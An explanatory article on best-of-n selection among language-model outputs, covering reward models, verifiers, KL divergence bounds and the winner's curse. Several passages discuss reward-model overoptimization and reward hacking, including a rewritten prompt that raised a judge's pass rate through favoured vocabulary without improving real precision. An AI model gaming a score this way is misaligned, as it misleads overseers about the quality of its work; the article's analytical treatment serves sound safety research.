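# Choosing among several model outputs by their proxy score

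## Several candidates and one choice

An AI system can produce several outputs for the same task and use only the one that scores highest on some automatic measure. WebGPT, a question-answering system that OpenAI described in 2021, did this. It was a version of the language model GPT-3 that could search the web, open pages and quote from them before writing an answer. For each question, the largest version searched and wrote 64 separate times. A second model, the reward model, scored each answer, and the system returned the one with the highest score. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, found that human judges preferred this answer to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The whole gain therefore came from writing more answers and choosing among them.

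Each of the 64 answers is a *candidate*, one of the n outputs that a system produces for the same task before choosing one of them. The *base policy* is the model that produces the candidates, seen as a probability distribution over outputs. Each candidate is a separate random draw from that distribution, so answers to the same question can differ. The *proxy score* is the number the system uses to rank candidates, and the *true value* is how good a candidate is by the standard that the proxy score stands in for.

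Engineers use a proxy because the true value takes a lot of work to measure. OpenAI points out that people have to check an answer carefully to learn whether it is factually accurate, and they can't do that 64 times for every question. A model that predicts what the checkers would prefer takes little effort to run. OpenAI adds that human preferences can themselves fail to measure what people care about, so a proxy may be wrong even when it predicts those preferences accurately.

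The procedure itself has the name *best-of-n*, and it is short:

1. Draw n candidates independently from the base policy.
2. Compute the proxy score of each.
3. Return the candidate with the highest proxy score and discard the rest.

In the notation of *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026), best-of-n outputs whichever of the answers y₁, …, yₙ to a task x has the highest score r(x, y). The method is also called rejection sampling or reranking. It leaves the base policy unchanged but needs more computation at the time of use, since writing 64 answers takes about 64 times as much computation as writing one. None of the three steps uses the true value of an answer, which affects the outcome only to the extent that the proxy score tracks it.

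### Where the scores come from

A reward model is a language model modified to output a single number and trained on human comparisons. People look at two outputs for the same task and mark the better one, and the model is trained to give that output the higher number. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) did this with summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Their training minimises −log σ(r(preferred) − r(other)), averaged over the pairs, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Applying σ to the gap between two scores therefore gives the predicted probability that people prefer the higher-scoring summary, which is about 73% for a gap of 1 point and 88% for a gap of 2.

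Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons can only determine the differences between scores, not their level. Adding 10 to every score would fit the data exactly as well. A reward model trained on comparisons can therefore rank candidates, but it has no natural pass mark.

The ranking is also not very precise. On news articles, which it had not trained on, the larger of two reward models that Stiennon and colleagues tested agreed with their human labelers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as the labelers agreed with one another (66.9%). But some of its errors favored longer summaries. When a labeler had improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

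A verifier is a model that estimates the probability that a solution is correct. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues built one for grade-school arithmetic in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They had a language model write 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a second model to predict the label. Some solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning are still labelled correct.

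For code, the score can come from a test suite, a set of small programs that run the candidate on chosen inputs and check its output. The proxy score is then the number of tests the candidate passes, which does not measure how it behaves on untested inputs. For a robot, the score can come from a simulator that predicts where each candidate action would lead.

### Redundancy before language models

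Producing something several times over is a much older engineering practice, and its original purpose was reliability. A machine with three copies of a part can keep working when one fails, and designers of computer hardware have long run two, three or four parallel channels for this reason. Copying a program doesn't give the same protection because, as Avizienis (1990) explains in *Software Fault Tolerance*, programs don't wear out. Their faults are design mistakes, which every copy shares. Redundant programs therefore have to differ, so separate teams have to write them. Avizienis quotes Dionysius Lardner, who in 1834 recommended checking a calculation by giving it to separate human computers, preferably using different methods. By 1990 the flight controls of the Boeing 737-300 and of Airbus airliners contained diverse hardware and software.

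Once there are several programs, something has to turn their several outputs into one. Two designs from the 1970s do this in different ways.

In *N-version programming*, which Avizienis and colleagues developed in Los Angeles from 1975, N teams write programs from the same specification without talking to each other. A general-purpose decision algorithm then runs on the results of all N programs and looks for a consensus. With three versions, two correct results outvote a wrong one. If there are only two versions, the system can detect a disagreement but can't resolve it, so it has to shut down safely or use another recovery procedure. Voting fails when most of the versions are wrong in the same way.

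*Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations* (Randell and Xu, 2025) traces *recovery blocks* to a research group in Newcastle and the 1975 paper that introduced them. The computer tries the programs, called alternates, one at a time. It saves its current state, runs the primary alternate, and applies an acceptance test to the result. If the result passes, the work continues and the other alternates never run. If it fails, the computer restores the saved state and tries the next alternate. If no alternate passes, the block reports an error to the program around it.

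The acceptance test is often deliberately crude. Melliar-Smith (1983), in *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*, gives the example of a block that sorts a list. Its test checks that the result is in order and that the sum of the items has not changed, because fully checking that the items are the same would take too much computation. A program that turned 3, 1, 2 into 2, 2, 2 would pass.

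Melliar-Smith also worked out how much such a test matters. Suppose that each alternate errs once in a thousand runs and the test misses one error in ten. A wrong result then slips out of a simple block about once in ten thousand runs, and this figure is practically the same for two alternates as for ten. Extra alternates make it less likely that the block runs out of options. They do nothing for the errors that the test cannot see. (The calculation assumes that alternates and test fail independently, which Melliar-Smith himself thought unrealistic for some faults.)

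Best-of-n is closer to the recovery block than to the vote. De Florio (2000), in *A Fault-Tolerance Linguistic Structure for Distributed Applications*, notes that a vote needs outputs that match, so it suits tasks with a single correct result, while a recovery block's acceptance test can approve quite different outputs as long as each is acceptable. Sixty-four essays on the same question will not match, but a judge built for that kind of task can still assess them one at a time.

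Best-of-n differs from a recovery block in how it judges outputs. A recovery block's acceptance test passes or fails each output, whereas best-of-n ranks them, and this changes the behaviour in two ways. First, best-of-n has no way to report failure. If all 64 answers are wrong, it returns a wrong one, and with a reward model there is no obvious score below which it should return no answer. Second, small differences in score decide the outcome. A recovery block uses the first result that passes, in an order chosen by the designer that starts with the program meant for normal use. Best-of-n prefers a candidate that scores 3.1 to one that scores 3.0, whatever caused the difference. A bad candidate has to outscore every good one to be chosen, which is harder than passing a test, but each further draw is another chance for a bad candidate to do so.

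The candidates in best-of-n all come from one base policy, so they may well share its mistakes, whereas the alternates in a recovery block are supposed to be different designs.

### Two different benefits

People who draw many candidates may be after either of two things, and it is easy to get one without the other.

One is *coverage*, the probability that at least one candidate is good. If each candidate is good with probability p, independently of the rest, then all n are bad with probability (1 − p)^n, and

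coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

A model that answers a hard question well only 5% of the time will produce at least one good answer in 64 draws with probability 1 − 0.95^64, or about 96%. More generally, if each of n draws has a small probability p of being good, the chance of at least one good answer is about 1 − e^(−np). This depends only on the product np, so a model with half the success rate needs about twice as many draws to have the same chance.

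The formula holds for one task at a time, and applying it to an average over tasks gives numbers that are much too high. Verdent's comparison of coding systems, *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), reports that the company's own coding agent resolved 76.1% of 500 software problems on a single attempt, and 81.2% when any one of three attempts could count. With p = 0.761 and n = 3, the formula gives 98.6%. The likely explanation is that the agent solves most of the problems nearly every time and some almost never, so extra attempts help only with those in between.

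Coverage also depends on how varied the base policy's outputs are, so a model that is better on one try can be a worse source of candidates. When Cobbe and colleagues trained the model that wrote their solutions, its single answers kept improving, more or less, with more passes over the training data. But the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 tries peaked within the first few passes and then dropped sharply, because the model had grown overconfident and its 100 tries were too similar. They therefore stopped training after two passes.

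High coverage helps only if the system picks a good candidate from the batch. Yano and colleagues write the success rate of best-of-n as a sum over k, the number of correct candidates. Each term is the probability of drawing exactly k correct candidates times the probability that the top scorer is then one of them. With a perfect score, the second factor is 1 whenever k is at least 1, so the success rate equals coverage, while with any real score the success rate is lower.

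The other benefit, and the one the aircraft designers wanted, is *protection*, meaning that no single bad output can do harm by itself. A three-way vote provides this by design, provided that the faults are independent, since one bad version is always in the minority. Best-of-n does not, because the coverage formula applies to bad candidates as well as good ones. If 1% of a model's outputs are dangerous, a batch of 64 contains at least one dangerous candidate about 47% of the time. Choosing from the batch at random would bring the risk back to 1%, so any protection must come from the score, which lowers the risk if dangerous candidates tend to score low and raises it if they tend to score high.

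### From summaries to software repair

Researchers were already ranking several samples from a language model by 2020, when one group did so for collaborative storytelling, with workers' preferences as the training signal. In the same year, Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n mainly to measure how summaries change as a system selects harder on a given score. They compared their reward models with ROUGE, an older metric that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. Selecting by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner, and at a much lower quality, than selecting by the reward models. This is an early observation of overoptimization, in which true value falls while the proxy score keeps rising.

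WebGPT made best-of-n part of its system design. Nakano and colleagues compared it with reinforcement learning, which uses the same reward model to retrain the base policy, and best-of-n did better. Judges preferred the retrained model to the original 58% of the time, and best-of-64 to the original 68% of the time. One reason they suggest is specific to browsing. A system with 64 attempts visits many more websites and can judge with hindsight which visits were useful. They chose n to suit the computing budget, with 4 candidates for their smallest model, 16 for the middle one and 64 for the largest. Judges preferred the largest model's answers to those of its human demonstrators 56% of the time.

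In the same period, Cobbe and colleagues reported that ranking 100 solutions with their verifier raised accuracy about as much as making the model 30 times larger. A large model with a small verifier also did much better than a small model with a large verifier, which they took as a hint that the verifier often relied on fairly coarse cues instead of checking the reasoning.

The method has stayed popular for practical reasons. Liu and colleagues note in their 2026 survey that it needs no further training and that engineers can add it to almost any model, including one already trained with reinforcement learning. They also note that a larger n may make it easier to find outputs that exploit the errors of a flawed reward model.

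Recent examples come mostly from software repair. SWE-bench, a common benchmark, consists of real problem reports from open-source projects, and a system has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab describes a system that draws 10 candidates for each report, each consisting of a code edit and a test the model wrote for it. The system runs the tests, keeps the three edits that pass the most, and sends them to a separate selection stage. The proxy score in the first round is therefore the number of model-written tests an edit passes. If the model misreads the report when writing a test, that test will favour edits based on the same misreading.

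Anthropic published two SWE-bench figures for its 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Verdent reproduces: 77.2% in the ordinary setting and 82.0% with parallel computation. The benchmark accepts one edit per problem, so a system that makes parallel attempts must choose one of them. The 4.8-point difference therefore reflects the combined effect of the extra attempts and the choice among them. Both examples are benchmark runs, so they don't show how often a commercial assistant draws several candidates before it answers an ordinary customer.

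## How strongly selection pushes on the score

Keeping the highest-scoring of several candidates makes high-scoring outputs more common than they are under the base policy. *Optimization pressure* is how far this selection moves the distribution of outputs away from the base policy and towards high proxy scores. For best-of-n, this shift can be described exactly and depends almost entirely on n.

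### The rank of the winner

Each output has a rank u between 0 and 1, which is the share of the base policy's outputs for the same task that score lower. An output with u = 0.99 outscores 99% of them. If no outputs tie, the rank of a single random draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, since 1% of draws land in the top 1%, 10% in the top 10%, and so on.

The winner of n draws ranks below u only if all n candidates do. The draws are independent, so this happens with probability u^n. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's rank:

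density = n u^(n−1).

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, use this argument to derive the full output distribution of best-of-n. For n = 1, the density over score percentiles is 1 everywhere. For n = 64, it is 64 at the top and practically zero in the middle, so an output with a middling score is almost never selected.

When the highest-scoring of n outputs is chosen, the chance that it comes from the top 1% of scores is 1 − 0.99^n, which is 1% for one output and about 47% for 64. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Whether or Where?* that benchmarks for reward models report how well they rank outputs on average, and most of those outputs rank too low for best-of-64 to return them often. A fault confined to the top 1% barely changes that average but can affect nearly half of the answers users see.

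The winner's average rank is n/(n + 1). This is the probability that the winner outscores one fresh draw from the base policy, because each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to be the highest and n of them are best-of-n's candidates. By its reward model's scores, WebGPT's best-of-64 answer should therefore beat a single answer about 98% of the time, but human judges preferred it only 68% of the time. Some of the difference comes from disagreement among judges, but selection clearly raised the score by much more than the improvement people noticed.

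Selection depends only on the order of the scores. Sriraman and Block (2026) point out in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that doubling every score leaves the winner unchanged. Two reward models used with the same n exert the same pressure, but they differ in which outputs they rank highest.

### The shift in nats

Researchers usually state optimization pressure as a KL divergence, which measures how far the probability distribution of outputs after selection is from the distribution before. It is the average, over the outputs that selection returns, of the natural logarithm of each output's probability after selection divided by its probability before. The units are called nats.

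Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an output at rank u by n u^(n−1). The logarithm of that factor is log n + (n − 1) log u, and the average of log u over winners is −1/n. So

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

| Candidates (n) | Winner comes from the top 1% | KL divergence (nats) | Winner's average score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.64 | 1.0 |
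| 64 | 47% | 3.17 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 5.91 | 3.2 |
| 60,000 | practically 100% | 10.0 | 4.3 |

The last column assumes that scores under the base policy follow a normal distribution. The other columns need no such assumption.

To illustrate these numbers, OpenAI considers a system that draws outputs until one lands in a chosen set, then returns it. That system's KL divergence from the base policy is minus the logarithm of the set's probability. So best-of-64 is about as far from the base policy as a random draw from the top 4% of scores. Because the best-of-n formula grows with the logarithm of n, each additional nat takes about 2.7 times as many candidates.

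The score also rises slowly. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves a limit that applies to any method, whether it selects among outputs or retrains the model. If the scores have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a method that shifts the output distribution by a KL divergence of D nats can raise the average score by at most σ√(2D). Best-of-64 has a KL divergence of 3.17 nats, which limits the gain to 2.5 standard deviations. It achieves 2.3, close to the most any method could at that divergence.

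### When the formula is only an upper bound

Many papers, including the one by Stiennon and colleagues, treated log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact divergence. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is in general only an upper bound. Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. For any n, selection can at most return the better output every time, which doubles its probability. The true divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.17 nats at n = 64 and keeps growing with n.

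The formula fails here because the candidates repeat. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For essays, where any exact text has a probability far below one in a million, the overstatement at n = 64 is less than 0.01 nats. When Beirami and colleagues asked one of Google's Gemma models "What is the capital of France?", the overstatement was already considerable at about 20 candidates.

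Tied scores have a similar effect. Mroueh shows that the formula is exact when there are infinitely many outputs, each with its own score, and the scores vary continuously. Test suites don't meet these conditions because many programs can get the same score. If 40% of a model's programs pass every test and the system breaks ties at random, more candidates can at most restrict the output to that 40%, so the divergence can't exceed log(1/0.4), about 0.92 nats.

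These errors can only make the formula overestimate how far best-of-n has moved from the base policy.

### What selection can do to rare outputs

Safety questions often concern outputs that the base policy produces very rarely. Let e be the probability that a single draw belongs to some class of outputs, such as programs that delete the user's files. Best-of-n can return such a program only if the batch contains one. By the coverage formula, the probability of that is 1 − (1 − e)^n, which cannot exceed the sum of the n separate chances:

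probability after selection ≤ 1 − (1 − e)^n ≤ n × e.

This argument doesn't use the score, so the bound holds even if an adversary designed the score. The bound is also tight, because if the file-deleting programs have the highest scores, the probability of selecting one is exactly 1 − (1 − e)^n. If they have the lowest scores, one is selected only when all n candidates are file-deleting programs, which has probability e^n.

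An output that the base policy cannot produce at all stays impossible, however bad the score is. This is weaker than it sounds. As Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a language model normally gives every possible text some positive probability, however tiny. The factor n is more useful, because it lets an engineer carry a test of the base policy over to the whole system. Suppose that a million single draws contain no dangerous output. At 95% confidence, e is then below about three in a million, so best-of-64 returns a dangerous output at most about once in 5,000 tasks, provided that the tasks resemble those in the test. (Quantilizers, which draw at random from a top-scoring fraction of outputs, rely on a similar bound.)

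A rate of one in 5,000 may still be far too high, because the bound limits only how much likelier an output becomes, not how much harm it does. If a one-in-a-million output is catastrophic, the expected number of catastrophes over a million tasks is one with single draws and up to 64 with best-of-64. With n = 60,000 samples per task, the same output could be selected up to 5.8% of the time.

A trial with few candidates can also miss a scoring fault that matters when there are more. Gui and colleagues apply the same inequality to the ranks. If a fault affects only the top 0.01% of outputs, it can change the average true value by at most 0.6% of its range at n = 64, but by up to 63% at n = 10,000.

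Sriraman and Block use the factor n to bound the reward model's error rate on selected outputs. Suppose the model puts 1% of random pairs from the base policy in the wrong order. When it compares best-of-64 outputs with single draws, the bound is 64%. This is a worst case, but a low error rate on ordinary outputs doesn't rule it out.

### Selection and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning raises the same score by retraining the base policy. A common version maximises the average score minus a penalty on the KL divergence from the base policy. The ideal solution multiplies the base policy's probability of each output by exp(βr), where r is the output's score and β sets the strength, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Best-of-n instead multiplies by n u^(n−1), where u is the fraction of the base policy's outputs that score lower. Doubling all the scores therefore strengthens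 reinforcement learning at a fixed β but doesn't change best-of-n.

In theory, the two methods can perform similarly. Beirami and colleagues analyzed a model with three possible outputs and found that the methods could produce quite different distributions but reached almost the same win rate for a given KL divergence.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n on models of the GPT-3 family that answered written instructions. They used a large "gold" reward model instead of human judges to measure true value cheaply, and fitted curves to the results. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain in gold score, and the gold score also began to fall at a much higher divergence. OpenAI reported at the time that in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement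 learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective declined. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 candidates to reach the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues suggest that best-of-n searches close to the base policy, with a divergence from it that grows like log n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy the previous step produced, and without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

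The difference also follows from the formulas. Best-of-n changes only how often each rank occurs. Outputs with the same score keep their relative probabilities, so all of the KL divergence goes into raising the score. Training can also change habits that don't affect the score. Suppose a model begins 1% of its answers with "Certainly", and training makes it begin every answer that way. This adds log 100, or 4.6 nats, of KL divergence, which is more than best-of-64 adds, and the score need not change. A small, well-aimed change to the model can also alter its behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence. For these reasons Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization between methods, although it works well for comparing runs of a single method.

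"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" proposes the proxy score as another measure of how much a method has optimized. When the gold score is plotted against the proxy score, best-of-n and reinforcement learning look much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score to match the gold score of best-of-n, but its gold score then peaked higher.

At the same KL divergence, reinforcement learning can in principle make a rare output much more likely than best-of-n can. Best-of-n multiplies an output's probability by at most n, and reinforcement learning has no corresponding limit. At 10 nats, best-of-n can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million output to at most 5.8%, while a training run limited to 10 nats could in principle raise it to about 76%.

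Many systems apply both methods, in which case selection can make an output at most n times as likely as it was under the trained model. If training has already made a bad output common, this bound gives little protection against it. Training can also make a model a worse source of candidates, as Cobbe and colleagues found. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) addresses a drop in best-of-n quality at large n after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards.

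### Distance from the base policy and errors in the score

Wahi extends the comparison to a third method, in which an optimizer rewrites the instructions and examples that a model reads before each task. Wahi builds on the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), which traces reward hacking to scores that capture too little of a rich goal, optimization that amplifies the resulting errors, and models and evaluators adapting to each other. Changing the weights, selecting among outputs and rewriting the prompt can all amplify errors in the score. In one production system that Wahi describes, a revised prompt adopted vocabulary that the judge model favoured. The judge's pass rate for the reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision at finding defects stayed the same.

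Ranking the three methods by how far they can move from the base policy does not work, as Wahi shows with a small example. A model has three equally likely outputs, all worthless, and the score overrates the second. One policy moves 0.28 nats from the base policy by shifting probability to the first output, which reduces the average overrating. Another moves only 0.013 nats but increases the average overrating because it shifts probability towards the second output.

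Limiting KL divergence gives some control over how much the score overrates the selected outputs. If the score's error always lies within a range of width M, a shift of D nats can change the average error by at most M√(D/2). For best-of-n, this bound is uninformative from 20 candidates on, because it then exceeds M, and the average error can never change by more than M anyway.

Which outputs the score overrates matters more than the size of the shift. Wahi calculates this for a model with five outputs whose average true value is 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. One proxy score overrates the two rarest outputs. Selecting by it raises the average true value to 0.68 at eight candidates, after a shift of 1.1 nats, but with many more candidates the rarest output dominates the selections and the average falls towards 0.10. Another proxy score overrates the most common output, which is worthless and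 makes up half of what the model produces. Selecting by that score lowers the average from the start, to 0.18 with two candidates and towards zero with more. The whole decline takes place within 0.69 nats, a smaller shift than the one that more than doubled the true value under the other score.

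## The winner's curse: why the chosen output is overrated

Wahi's second proxy score did harm because it gave one particular worthless output too high a rating. But even a score whose errors average out to zero for every candidate will, on average, overrate the candidate it ranks highest. A candidate can come out on top because it is good or because the error happened to raise its score, and usually both have contributed.

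James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in a 2006 paper on decision analysis, the practice of estimating each option's value and recommending the option with the highest estimate. They had in mind cases like a $50,000 study of several options whose true values might cost millions to work out. The older name, *winner's curse*, comes from auctions.

### Three options of equal value

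Their simplest example has three options, each worth zero. An analyst estimates each one with an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so a decision maker who picks that option will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. The expected disappointment rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten, according to the pages reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019). With 64 equally good candidates, it would be 2.3 standard deviations of the error.

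The disappointment shrinks when the options differ, because the best one then often wins on merit. Smith and Winkler tried true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, but a mistake in their simulation made the curse look much milder than it is. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, replaced the figures:

| Gap between neighbouring options (Δ) | Expected disappointment, 2006 | Expected disappointment, corrected | Chance of choosing the best option |
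|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The 0.85 for equal options was always correct. Ben-Haim's notes, written more than a decade after the correction, still have the old numbers for the other cases.

### Why the average error can't be negative

A short proof in Ben-Haim's notes covers every case of this kind. Let v be a candidate's true value and s its score, and suppose the scores are unbiased, meaning that if the system scored the same candidate many times, the average would be v. Write w for the candidate with the highest score and b for the one with the highest true value. Then

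s_w − v_w ≥ s_w − v_b ≥ s_b − v_b.

The first step holds because v_b is at least as large as v_w, and the second because s_w is at least as large as s_b. The scores don't affect which candidate is truly best, so the error in b's score averages zero. The average of s_w − v_w is therefore zero or more, and it is above zero whenever another candidate has some chance of outscoring the best one. The argument doesn't require the errors to be independent, normal or equally large.

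Training a reward model on comparisons doesn't fix the overall level of its scores, so calling a score "too high" requires a reference point. Gao and colleagues shifted each model's scores so that the base policy's outputs averaged zero, and rescaled them to fit a separate set of labels. On a scale like that, the winner's curse means that the chosen output's lead over an ordinary candidate is smaller in true value than in score.

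### Many bidders or many candidates

In *The Winner's Curse*, Thaler (1988) traces the auction version to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who described it in 1971. Several companies want the drilling rights to the same piece of land. Each has its own experts estimate the value, and the company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most. The winner may then pay more than the land is worth, or make a smaller profit than it expected. Thaler counts both as forms of the curse.

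Bazerman and Samuelson reproduced the effect with business students at Boston University, who bid for jars of coins and other small objects. Each jar was worth $8. The students' guesses averaged only $5.13, yet the winning bids averaged $10.01.

In an auction, many evaluators estimate the value of one item, whereas in Smith and Winkler's version a single evaluator estimates the value of many. Best-of-n works the second way, since one reward model might score 64 different answers. Extra bidders in an auction raise the highest estimate without making the item any better. Extra candidates raise the highest error too, but they also make the batch more likely to contain a very good answer. That advantage disappears when all the options are equally good, as in Smith and Winkler's three-option example, and the arithmetic is then the same as in the auction.

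### How much of a high score is luck

Suppose the true values of a base policy's outputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the score adds an independent normal error with the same mean and variance. The scores then have variance 2, or a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score averages 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. True value and error have the same distribution, so on average each contributes half of the top score, and the winner's true value averages 1.77.

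When the two variances differ, the split follows their ratio. Let the true values have mean m and variance τ², let the errors have mean 0 and variance σ², and define

k = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

Now take the part of the true value that a straight-line prediction from the score leaves over, v − m − k(s − m). Its covariance with s is τ² − k(τ² + σ²), which is zero. Since v and s are jointly normal, zero covariance makes this remainder independent of the score, so it averages zero at every score. Rearranging gives

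average true value at score s = m + k(s − m).

The other candidates' scores are also independent of the remainder, so the formula still holds when s is the highest score in the batch. Gao and colleagues prove a version of this formula and show that it holds approximately for small, bounded errors with any distribution, as long as the true values are normal. They interpret it as optimization pressure being divided between true value and noise in proportion to their variances.

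For equal variances, k is one half:

| Candidates (n) | Average top score | True value of the top scorer | True value of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the expected highest of n standard normal draws approaches √(2 log n) as n grows, though for four candidates this formula gives 1.67 instead of the true 1.03.

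Work on AI alignment usually treats this effect as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. In *regressional Goodhart*, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for a lot of noise. In the basketball example from Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, height helps, but a random seven-foot person in their twenties would probably lose to the best player, who is 6′3″.

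### Overrated but still the best bet

The candidate with the highest score is still the best choice in expectation, even if it scores 3.55 and is worth only 1.77, because under the formula a higher score means a higher expected true value. Selection has also raised the average true value from 0 to 1.77, and anyone who gave up best-of-n because its top scores are exaggerated would lose that gain. The statistician Andrew Gelman likewise argues in his 2026 blog post *The optimizer's curse* that the optimizer's decisions may be fine, and that the mistake is taking the winning estimate at face value.

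In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) study companies that test several versions of a product and adopt the most successful. They distinguish overrating the winner from regret, which they define as the true value of the best option minus that of the chosen one. With 100 candidates in the example above, the winner is overrated by 1.77, and the regret is 2.51 − 1.77, or about 0.73. Regret depends only on which option the company picks, so correcting the winner's estimate afterwards does not reduce it. In their simulations, choosing by the plain averages worked best. When the versions were equally good or nearly so, cross-fitting, which uses separate parts of the data for choosing and for estimating, best predicted the winner's later performance.

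The noise in the example makes the gain look twice as large as it is, but it reduces the real gain by only 29% compared with a perfect score. The remaining 71% equals the correlation between score and true value. In the normal model, the fraction of the gain that remains equals this correlation exactly for any amount of noise.

Gui and colleagues prove that if the error is normal and independent of true value, the winner's average true value never falls as n grows, whatever the distribution of true values. This is because the slope of expected true value against score equals the variance of true value at that score divided by the variance of the error, so it can't be negative. The result can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed. Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall under strong selection and concluded that normal, independent error could not fully explain the drop.

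The exaggeration matters when someone uses the score for more than ranking. Suppose an answer needs a true value of at least 3 before a system can safely use it without a human check. The typical winner among 100 candidates scores 3.55, so it appears to meet the standard. But true values at that score average 1.77 with a standard deviation of 0.71, so only about 4% of such winners actually meet it. The exaggeration also affects decisions about how many candidates to generate, because going from 100 to 1,000 raises the top score by 1.04 but the winner's true value by only half as much.

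### Correcting the estimate

Smith and Winkler correct the scores by using Bayes' rule to combine each one with what one would have expected before seeing it. In the normal model this gives the formula above, which pulls every score towards the mean m. This adjustment, called *shrinkage*, lowers the winner's score from 3.55 to 1.77 and reduces the average disappointment to zero.

If m and k are known, the size of the adjustment depends on the score, not on the number of candidates. A larger batch makes the winner more overrated only because its score is higher. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*, demonstrates this with a simulation in which the error variance was four times the variance of the true values. He picked some items at random from groups of ten and others because they had the highest measurement in their group. In theory, each extra point of measurement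 should raise the expected true value by 0.2 points. Senn's estimates were 0.19 for the random items and 0.20 for the winners.

If every candidate has the same m and k, shrinkage preserves their order and the system returns the same output as before. The choice can change only when the candidates differ in their expected quality before scoring or in how reliable their scores are. A comment under Muehlhauser's post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. One label reads 50 and is exact. For each of the other nine, someone rolled two 20-sided dice and added the difference to the true number, and the highest of these labels reads 60. The nine labels have a variance of about 72, and the dice alone would produce 66.5, so the nine boxes probably differ very little in their contents. Shrinking the 60 towards the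 nine labels' average of 48.6 gives about 49, which makes the box marked 50 the better choice. Each of the nine boxes with noisy labels actually held 45 coins.

The same thing can happen with program code. Suppose that one program passes all 3 of its tests and another passes 29 out of 30. By raw pass rate the first one wins. If every underlying pass rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule puts the chance of passing one more test at 80% for the first program and 94% for the second. (Pessimistic selection goes further and deducts something extra for uncertainty.)

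All this depends on having a reasonable prior, and Ben-Haim asks where one would come from. Senn shows how much the choice of prior can change the estimate. In one of his examples, the top measurement is 3, the others average 1, and the error variance is half the prior variance. If the items are independent draws from a known population, the best estimate for the winner is 2, however many others there are. If instead all the items in a group are equally good and only the groups differ, the best estimate with 100 items is about 1.0, because the other 99 measurements are also evidence about the winner.

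Candidates for the same task are a group in Senn's sense, since some tasks are much harder than others. A verifier's probabilities may therefore be well calibrated over a whole set of problems and still be too high for the chosen solutions to the hard ones. If all 100 solutions to a problem are wrong, the highest probability among them should have been zero.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) says the regressional form of Goodhart's law seems easiest to beat, by using Bayes' rule, while Manheim and Garrabrant say it cannot be avoided. The two claims are compatible because Bayes' rule removes the average overestimate but can't recover the regret of 0.73 in the example. That regret goes down only if the score itself becomes more accurate.

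### Errors that all candidates share

An error that raises every candidate's score by the same amount doesn't change which one wins. If a reward model overrates answers about cooking, the scores of all 64 answers to a cooking question rise equally.

Shared errors also weaken the winner's curse. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options whose estimates are each too high or too low by one point, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the chosen option is overrated by half a point on average. If both estimates always have the same error, the chosen option is not overrated on average, although each estimate is still off by a point.

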